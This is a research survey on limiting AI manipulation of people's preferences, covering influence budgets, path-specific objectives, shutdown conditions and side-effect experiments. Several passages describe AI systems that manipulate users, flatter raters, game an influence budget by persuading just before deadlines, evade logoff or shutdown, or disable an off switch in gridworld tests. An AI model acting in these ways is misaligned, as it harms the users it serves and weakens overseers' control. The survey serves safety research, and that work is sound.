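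In an earlier discussion of *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), one commenter worried that small errors in an AI's understanding of how a person wants her values to develop could grow into a large drift. If the AI answers to the person as she is now, and it has just persuaded her of something false, nothing returns her to what she thought before. Another commenter accepted this but still considered the current person the only workable standard. He thought the aim was for her values to change in the way she wanted, so that she would be no worse off than if she had reflected without an AI. The calculation above suggests that a one-minute comparison can't check whether this aim is met, because each step may look like ordinary reflection and the persuasion is visible only in the combined direction of all 300.

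### Harms's second thoughts

In a follow-up essay, Harms withdrew the power formula because of its minus sign. The similarity factor would not have corrected this flaw. For example, when the servants bring Queen Alice slops, the power score rises, but the similarity stays at 1 because she still prefers pizza.

The essay also weakened Harms's more general hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws, and so improve with each correction. He now thinks this would be harder than he had assumed, because two AIs can behave almost identically and be very different inside. A small improvement in behaviour may therefore require a completely different design, and a change that large could make the AI worse.

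He also expects the warning signs to disappear before the problem does. He compares this to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can adjust parts until the noise stops, but to know whether the fault is gone, she has to drive the car or have a good theory of engines. Similarly, developers who train an assistant until its conversations no longer look manipulative might have removed the manipulation or only its visible signs.

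This matters for the training examples that Harms prefers to formulas. He would begin with a narrow set of familiar tasks, list as exhaustively as possible what manipulation would look like in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers could then relax the restrictions gradually. Dai feared that such examples would mix several ideas of what manipulation is, and that the AI would generalise sensibly from them only by luck. According to the notes to an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded with Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested Harms's approach.

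### An ordinary amount of influence

In a different reply to Harms, one reader accepted that a teacher will change her students and suggested that an AI could track how much influence it is supposed to have in a given situation and avoid using more. If someone asked it for a philosophy lesson, the AI would consider simple ways of teaching one, forecast how much each would change her values, and choose one with a typical effect. This would rule out both an unusually persuasive lesson and one designed to leave all her opinions exactly as they were. If the AI was unsure how much influence she wanted, it would ask her.

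The baseline here is an ordinary lesson, much like the ordinary tutor that can stand in for Armstrong and Levinstein's AI. This baseline removes the penalty on normal learning. It also removes the reward for brainwashing the student back to her old values afterwards, because that would move her away from the typical result.

Harms liked the idea but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with an allowance of influence might use it to make a deal with the propagandist. For example, an AI asked to teach philosophy could give a deliberately dull logic lesson that leaves the student's values unchanged, then use the saved influence to promote a sponsor's candidate. The total influence would be ordinary for a philosophy lesson, but the student had not approved using it to promote a candidate.

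### Limits on each step and on the total

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea of an allowance into a formula. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at time t, and they compare the preferences expected under the AI's policy with those expected under a baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

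Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

The number δ_max is the most the AI may shift the person's preferences at any step, and B limits the total shift over the whole period. The baseline depends on the setting. It may be a minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

The table applies this to an invented ten-week course. A score from 0 to 100 measures how much the student cares about animal welfare, and each gap is the difference between her expected scores with the AI and with a human tutor. The limit at each step is 10 points, and the total budget is 60.

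| How the gap develops | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 point every week | 10 | 55 | Yes |
| Jumps to 10 in week 1 and stays there | 10 | 100 | No |
| Jumps to 10 in week 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Grows by 3 points every week | 30 | 165 | No |

Unlike Harms's one-minute comparison, this method catches slow drift, because both forecasts run from the start of the course. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the student is from the baseline, however long she took to get there. Under the formula, she may move 10 points in an afternoon but not 11 over several years. To limit the speed, the formula would have to measure how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

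In three of the four cases the student ends up 10 points from the baseline, but under the sum the AI uses far less of its budget if it waits until the last week. An AI with a fixed period to work in would therefore do best to persuade people just before the period ends. This would be especially harmful if the period ended on the day of an election or a large purchase.

Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss polarisation. An AI that is equally likely to push someone 10 points up or 10 points down has an expected effect of zero. If the AI did this to millions of people, about half would move each way, and it would have used none of its budget.

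A budget also gives the AI no reason to stay below the limit. If flattery earns more reward than explanation, the AI can use all 10 points on flattery. Kanwal and Tran don't expect the budget alone to prevent this. It is one of five constraints, and another forbids the AI to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. Together, the two would rule out a small conversion that used faked photographs. They would still permit one that used true but carefully selected facts, as long as the selection didn't make the person's beliefs less accurate.

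### Who sets the budget

Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open, and they acknowledge that each choice involves a judgment about what is acceptable. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant that remembers its user for years would need stricter guarantees than a tool she uses once. This principle doesn't specify how strict the guarantees should be for either system.

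The student herself could set the budget. She knows what she wants from a lesson, and someone who asks for help becoming braver may want a large change. But an assistant could persuade her to raise the budget. Harms gives an example of how hard such wishes can be to interpret. On Monday he wants to be someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should ignore the wish and follow his actual instructions. A budget set on this principle would depend on what the student had explicitly authorised, not on what the AI believed she would like to become.

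A company that sells the assistant would benefit from a generous budget, at least if influence keeps customers coming back. A regulator could set a single limit for everyone, but a change that is ordinary for a fourteen-year-old might be alarming in a fifty-year-old. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that preferences shift with age and that adolescents are particularly sensitive to rewards and to their peers. Several assistants with separate budgets could also together change a person's values much more than any one of them is allowed to.

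The standard of comparison is just as hard to choose. A budget based on the ordinary influence of other AIs will rise as they become more persuasive. One based on the influence of the rest of society might permit even more. In the discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*, one commenter expected that once superintelligent AIs exist, all or most contact between people will pass through them. Another replied that changes in jobs, compulsory schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had plausibly altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. If the second commenter is right, a budget based on those changes would be too large to restrict a chatbot much.

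Kanwal and Tran consider a baseline of no intervention suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate where a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. A strict budget for changes from that baseline would stop an assistant from turning a non-smoker into a smoker, but also from helping a smoker lose the desire to smoke.

Armstrong doubts that anyone can choose the standard without working out what the person should value. In his example, a billionaire with only vague ideas about charity wants to leave his money to a good one, and asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could interest him in low administrative costs, animals, health or the needs of his own community, and each would fit his present values fairly well. To know which lesson would mislead him, the valet would have to know what he ought to value in the end. Armstrong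 argues that an AI that knew this could simply pursue those values, so a rule against influencing them would add little. A budget requires less knowledge, since it can limit the damage from a bad lesson without identifying the best one. But it doesn't determine which of several equally influential lessons the valet should give.

### Preference or self-control

Every penalty on change in someone's values requires an estimate of those values, usually based on their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour alone is not enough to determine a person's preferences. They describe behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the result of the person's preferences and a planner. The planner is whatever turns preferences into actions, including skill, habits, biases and self-control.

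A person's behaviour always fits at least three explanations. She may want what her actions achieve and be perfectly good at getting it, want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or want nothing and act from habit. All three predict the same behaviour, so more observations can't decide between them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. To rule them out, an observer has to assume something about how people's wishes relate to their actions.

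Because of the same gap, a change in preferences can be mistaken for a change in ability. Suppose the student ordered a burger nine days out of ten before a series of conversations with the assistant, and a salad nine days out of ten afterwards. Both explanations in this invented table fit her lunch records.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | Prefers burgers and acts on it 90% of the time | Prefers salads and acts on it 90% of the time |
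| Her self-control improved | Prefers salads and acts on it 10% of the time | Prefers salads and acts on it 90% of the time |

The same lunches can count for or against the assistant, depending on whether her taste changed or her self-control improved. If her taste changed, the assistant lowered the similarity in Harms's formula and should lose credit. If her self-control improved, it should gain credit, because it made her more powerful without changing her values. A propagandist could use the second description for any convert, by claiming that she had always held her beliefs and had only gained the courage to act on them.

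In practice, people would ask her. If she had complained for years about giving in to burgers, the self-control explanation would be far more likely. But what she says is also behaviour, and it is evidence about her preferences only if she knows them and reports them sincerely. That is usually reasonable to assume about a friend, but less so when the assistant may have changed how she describes her past, for instance by convincing her that she had always secretly disliked meat.

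### Asking changes the answer

Asking people about their preferences creates its own problem, because they partly construct those preferences while answering. Kanwal and Tran review several decades of research on this. People express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people favoured a medical treatment more when they were told its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers.

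Asking people what they prefer can influence their preferences even after they answer. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in how it forms.

An assistant that surveyed a student's values before and after each lesson would change them slightly with every survey. A student who has never thought about animal welfare, for example, may make up an answer to the first survey and then stick to it. Some of the measured change would then come from the questions rather than the lesson. If the assistant were allowed to cause only a small amount of change, the surveys alone could use up that allowance. Surveying less often would reduce this problem but provide less information about the assistant's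 effects.

If the assistant also chooses how to ask, it can influence its own score. A student who is unsure what she now thinks about meat might give her old answer to one wording and a new answer to another. An assistant penalized for value change would score better by using the wording that gets the old answer. Kanwal and Tran separate the AI's actions from the structure of the interaction, which includes how the system frames options and asks for input, and assign that structure to designers and institutions. This would prevent the assistant from choosing wording to improve its score, as long as it could not rephrase the questions in conversation.

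When a person has no settled preference, even a perfect questionnaire can't measure one. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* treats this as a difficulty for every plan to have AI help people achieve their goals, since those goals are underdetermined and easy to manipulate. Armstrong's billionaire is an example. Suppose he is equally likely to settle on any of three kinds of charity if the AI does nothing, and that a conversation with it raises the probability of one to 80% and leaves the others at 10% each. The similarity falls to 0.63, below the 0.78 for the student who joined the political movement. Harms's formula therefore penalises an AI more for helping the billionaire make up his mind than for the propaganda that changed the student's.

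## Penalising the route of influence instead of its size

A penalty on the size of a change is the same for a helpful conversation and a propaganda campaign if they move a person equally far. Another approach is to base the penalty on how the change comes about and whether the AI gains by it. For example, a video feed rewarded for clicks has an incentive to anger a user who clicks more when angry. If her anger had no effect on its reward, the feed would have no such incentive, though it might still anger her by accident.

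### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a chart of what affects what. A decision node stands for the AI's choice, a utility node for the reward it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out what an AI could have a reason to observe or control.

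For a feed that earns a point per click, the arrows form two routes from the recommendation to the reward:

- recommendation → clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's preferences → clicks → reward

On the shorter route, the feed shows a user something she likes and she clicks on it, which is the service people want. On the longer route, the recommendation changes what she likes, and she clicks because of her new tastes.

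Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the AI's stake in the longer route an instrumental control incentive. An AI has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the AI's reward when it follows its best policy. U(X_d) is the reward it would get if X alone took the value that some other action d would have given it. If the averages of U and U(X_d) differ, the AI's influence on X affects its reward.

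This table uses invented numbers for one user over a month.

| What the feed shows her | Clicks per 100 videos | Clicks if she had the tastes that cooking videos would have given her |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos | 40 | 40 |
| Angry political videos | 60 | 30 |
| Conspiracy films | 55 | 50 |

The feed gets the most clicks by showing the political videos. But half of those 60 clicks depend on the videos changing her tastes, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive over her preferences.

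A designer can often spot the danger without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the test depends on how well the designer knows which arrows belong in the diagram.

They also suggest rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for her real clicks. The feed would then gain nothing by changing her tastes. The model has to predict what she would click on with her original tastes, so the designers might train it to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered that post by itself.

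### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this idea into a training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's political views are an example. Even a designer who could rank them from better to worse might think it wrong to build the ranking into a feed. The method therefore tries to remove the AI's incentive to control the user's views, without specifying which views the user should have.

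It works in four steps:

1. The designer separates the delicate part of the world, Z, from the rest.
2. She chooses a default action for the AI and forecasts how Z would develop after it.
3. For each action the AI might take, she simulates the effects on everything else but makes Z follow the forecast.
4. She trains the AI to maximise its reward in that simulation.

The score for an action a is therefore

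score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where ā is the default action and Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been after the default. The forecast must not depend on a, or the incentive would come back. Ideally the designer simulates a default policy that she trusts. If she can't, she can use a rule of thumb about how preferences usually drift, or simply assume that they stay as they are.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing him gains it nothing and it takes the long path.

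However, if the person falls into the river for some other reason, including an accidental push from the agent, the agent takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it sometimes pushed him in by accident and then took the open path. They think this flexibility is often desirable. It could be less desirable in a feed, because a user whom the feed had accidentally turned towards conspiracy films would get more of them once the forecast started from her new tastes.

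### Influence without an incentive

The feed in the table shows why removing the incentive to influence someone doesn't remove the influence. With cooking videos as the default, a path-specific objective scores the three options by the last column. The feed switches from the political videos, which now score 30, to the conspiracy films, which score 50. Changing her tastes no longer adds to the score, but the films still change them.

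Farquhar and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommended the articles and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with a recommender winning loyalty through good service.

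Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less with a path-specific objective than with ordinary training, regardless of the kind of forecast used. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences also drifted when the system chose articles at random, and accurate recommendations increased the drift because they showed people the same topic repeatedly. The simulation assumes that people come to like what they see, so it shows how the method works but isn't evidence of how fast real tastes change.

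The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand pressure from many directions. They also describe a case where beliefs are not stable, because the content that most interests a user, given her present world view, would also radicalise her. They know of no way to prove that any system is stable.

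Experiments also cannot measure the score directly when the AI acts over several steps. Nobody can observe how a person would respond to a month of conspiracy films with the tastes they would have had after a month of cooking videos instead. A designer has to simulate the user or make assumptions about them, and also has to decide how to distinguish preferences from beliefs and moods.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

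An incentive is only one factor that might make influence manipulative. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review definitions of manipulation, focusing especially on cases that no designer intended. They find that the definitions draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and that each causes difficulties.

An AI can have an incentive to manipulate people and never learn how. It can also manipulate them without an incentive. For example, a language model may copy manipulative dialogue from novels in its training data. Even an untrained system could produce a perfectly manipulative message at random, though this is very unlikely.

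Requiring intent would exclude such flukes. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One definition they cite, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had other options, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. These conditions are difficult to check in a language model because its representation of the world is hard to interpret. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that keeps its influence over the person.

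Courts could attribute intent to an AI without examining its internal workings. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers basing the attribution on what the system's designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects people could have foreseen. Under the last standard, which resembles negligence, a company that could have predicted years of mindless scrolling would be responsible for it even if no one had planned it.

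Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence she knows about persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a classic counterexample. A chatbot that tells a user how lonely it will be if she logs off hides very little, and she may stay while feeling free to leave.

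Manipulation is still commonly defined as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. To test whether exposing the tactics protects users, the study measures how far their beliefs shift. So researchers may define manipulation by its route and still measure the size of its effects. Asking people whether they noticed the influence isn't a reliable alternative, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

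Harm seems the most important of the four, but judging it requires a standard for what is good for someone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation forms. Far more people register as donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, largely because changing a default takes effort. The opt-out default may be a beneficial manipulation, or it may harm people by bypassing their judgement. Judging harm also requires a baseline. The effect of a particular feed on a user could be compared with that of a competitor's feed, a feed that shows the newest posts first, or no platform at all.

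Some researchers avoid the question of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system would then count as manipulative even if it chose the order of a student's maths exercises to help her learn more.

### Keeping the off switch useful

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask more narrowly whether a person can still stop the AI when she should. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might shape the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or open a new chat window when she tries to leave.

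They write H = 0 for her request to shut down, S = 0 for an actual shutdown, and U for how well things go for her, with 0 as a neutral level. The chatbot has to meet three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she asks it to shut down, it always does, whatever led her to ask.
- **Vigilance:** She asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she could expect to do better without the chatbot.
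- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting it down never leaves her below the neutral level on average.

Together these guarantee that the chatbot does her no harm on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, she tells it to stop and it stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Without caution, the chatbot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

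Obedience and vigilance also give a precise version of Turner's non-obstruction, the requirement that people with many different goals do at least as well with the AI as without it. Carey and Everitt prove that a chatbot meets both conditions exactly when it would be non-obstructive under every change in its user's values and behaviour that left her equally vigilant. This result rules out a chatbot that tricks the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. Such a chatbot would shut down whenever it should, but it would fail her as soon as she simply wanted it to obey.

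Carey and Everitt acknowledge that under these conditions the AI could still change a person's mood, her preferences or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to make up for it. For example, it might cure cancer but also manipulate her into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would have no reason to switch it off.

Vigilance and caution also depend on U, which represents what she really values. As with Armstrong's valet, anyone who knew U could simply pursue it, but Carey and Everitt hope that existing methods can approximate both without full knowledge of U, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her. For caution, they suggest penalties such as attainable utility preservation.

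### A documentary and a feed

Two invented cases illustrate these ideas. In one, an AI makes a documentary about factory farming for a charity, which rewards it for each viewer who later eats less meat. The facts are accurate and the argument is clear from the title. In the other, a recommender system gets a point for each click, and over a year one user goes from watching cooking videos to watching conspiracy films. Nobody at the company wanted this change or noticed it.

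| | Documentary | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI gain by changing preferences? | Yes | Yes, unless its training removes the incentive |
| Does it plan the change? | Yes | Hard to tell |
| Is the influence hidden? | The aim is open, but much of the editing isn't | Mostly |
| Does it harm the viewer? | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard, though she loses many hours |
| Would she stop watching when she should? | Probably | Often not |

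Judged by incentive and intent, the well-meant documentary looks worse than the feed. Removing its incentive to change viewers would also remove its purpose, and a path-specific objective would reward it only for viewers who were going to give up meat anyway. Yet Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns also try to change what people want, and that many people consider this a proper part of their work. The designer could exempt the documentary because viewers know what it is for, but viewers who know a film's aim may still not notice how its music affects them.

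The feed has the opposite problem. Its designers can remove its incentive to change users, yet a user's tastes can continue to drift. The feed can still be penalised for being covert, since few people understand how it chooses videos. Publishing the method would help only if the user understood it and remembered it while watching.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about the influence itself. A platform could ask a user how much time she wants to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether she approves of how she has changed. These questions would distinguish the two cases fairly well if the documentary's viewers were glad to have seen it and the feed's user regretted her year on it. But companies may not like the answers, and a user who has come to believe the conspiracy films may say she approves.

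### When the reward function changes

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues study which of her answers should count. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function. They add a set of possible cognitive states, written θ, and give each its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The AI's action can therefore change both the world and the function that scores it.

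The main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, he rates exposure at −100 points and doesn't want to be shown such content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he has become one, he rates each further exposure at +100 and wants to keep seeing the content, even if he later loses interest. No policy is best by both standards. If the AI adds up his ratings as they occur, the first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step.

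Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the AI should follow.

| Rule | Who judges | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards any change that makes her approve |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in old views or make her later self miserable |
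| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version of her that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may lead her away from that version |
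| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Training recommendation systems on clicks is close to real-time reward. Chatbots are often trained on ratings from people who have just read an answer, which is similar to final reward. An answer that persuades the rater gets a good rating no matter how it persuades them. Carroll and colleagues see this as one way to understand flattery by chatbots.

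An AI that keeps to a person's initial preferences can't gain by giving her new ones, but it may hold her to the old ones even when they are harmful. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will try to keep him one, and it will draw him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient with unhealthy habits of thought might similarly encourage those habits.

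Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign, but it also can't take into account that clickbait will lose the user's trust. For a simple class of cases, Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, the AI will always have an incentive to change someone if it plans far enough ahead and she would on average give higher scores after the change than she could without it.

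Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when every version of the person that could exist would do at least as well as under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward that version θ would expect from policy π. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one such that no other passing policy is better for some versions without being worse for others. This resembles non-obstruction, with the goals limited to those the person could come to have. But it gives every possible version of the person a veto, so in Bob's case the AI has to do nothing.

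Bob's two reward functions could be exactly the same in a very different case. Suppose he dreads therapy, and the AI could persuade him to start a course that he would come to value. Leaving him alone seems less clearly right here. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the model sometimes can't determine which influence is acceptable. A designer has to make that judgement or accept an AI that rarely does anything.

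### Earlier, later and ideal selves

Philosophers have argued about this choice for decades, and Carroll and colleagues adapt one example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An AI that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, which loses 10 points per step when judged by his later preferences.

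The best argument for following the earlier self is that the AI hasn't influenced that self yet. If later approval were enough, an AI could justify any change by altering the person until they approved of it. People also sometimes ask others to hold them to their present values. In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. Because he expects to become more conservative with age, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. If she revokes it years later at his request, she seems to betray the young man who trusted her. But a rule that always sided with the earlier self would also hold adults to the views they had at fifteen.

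The later self has experience that the earlier one lacks, and has to live with the result. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes this hard to dismiss. She argues that a person who has never had a child can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and that becoming one may change what she cares about, so her present preferences are a poor guide to whether she should have one. Paul doesn't conclude that the later self must be right, but she suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. This defence suits the student who takes up philosophy better than it suits Bob, who did not set out to discover anything.

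Disputes between a person's earlier and later selves might be settled by an ideal self. A change is then good for her if she would want it under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. This explains why people can be wrong about themselves both before and after a change, and it gives a manipulator no credit for approval based on false beliefs. But it is hard to find out what the ideal self would want. Carroll and colleagues note that one early version of the theory required an observer who knows and perceives everything. No real person can reach that state, so somebody has to decide how to correct her actual answers, and two careful people could correct them differently.

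Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues for giving weight to a person's past, present and future values together. This seems closer to how people make large decisions than following the values of only one self. A woman deciding whether to move abroad may care about what she used to hope for and what she will want at sixty. But an AI that can change her also affects how many of her future selves agree with it. If every year counted equally, forty contented years as a conspiracy theorist would outweigh one year of horror at the prospect of becoming one. Giving more weight to the selves closest to her present one would reduce this problem, but would also discount the people she might become through learning.

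Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled any of this. They also note that their model's reward functions score states and actions, so a person can't directly express a preference about how her values change. If the model included such preferences, a student could agree in advance to be persuaded by fair argument but not by flattery, without knowing what either would lead her to believe. It is less clear what the user of a video feed could refuse in advance, because each video may be one she would have been happy to watch.

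## Experiments in simulated worlds and on simulated users

Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in simulation, where they can run the same world with and without the AI. The early worlds contained boxes, vases and coloured cells. Later ones contain simulated users whose preferences an AI can change. These are closer to the example of the student and her philosophy lesson, but the researchers had to decide how the users' preferences change.

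### Gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in four small gridworlds. Two were the sushi restaurant and the conveyor belt with the vase. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The fourth tested whether an agent would disable its off switch.

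The table gives scores for relative reachability, which penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach, with each of the three baselines. A score of 1 means that the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means that it did the damage the world was built to test for. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the beginning | Stepwise inaction |
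|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the sushi and vase worlds, the agent did well with no penalty, and a penalty with the wrong baseline made it do worse. Results were much the same with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve. In the off-switch world, with inaction from the beginning as the baseline, both penalties stopped the agent from disabling the switch only when they counted gains as well as losses.

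These tests gave the penalties two advantages that the designer of a tutoring assistant lacks. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers really wanted. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The only person in any of these worlds is the diner at the end of the sushi belt, and the agent can take away his meal but can't change his taste for sushi.

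### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in a much larger world, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which the agent can wreck just by walking past, with no effect on its task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

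*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game at a time when impact measures such as AUP still needed more research to work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens, so Turner and colleagues could not use many random auxiliary goals as they had in the gridworlds. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

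| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 111% | 39% |

A single arbitrary goal was enough to protect many of the green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to reach, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. A student's views on meat are different, because few of an assistant's possible goals depend on them.

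Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the three tasks without spreading cells, agents trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents but earned less reward. When yellow cells were spreading, they usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight of AUP's penalty far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

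SafeLife contains no people, and Turner and colleagues write that they neither assume nor model another agent. Later work has extended the method in other directions. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) tested a different side-effect method in the same game. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty as results come in, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone would need to write a scoring function for changes in a user's mind, but the method could in principle use one.

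### Hidden incentives

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making its audience easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the audience can change because readers develop new interests or because some readers leave. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the recommender's score may rise even though nobody's preferences have changed, so a penalty on preference change would not apply.

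Developers might hope to prevent this by training the system only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing from a future audience. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether that works. At each step an agent can cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step, so an agent trained only on its present score should always defect.

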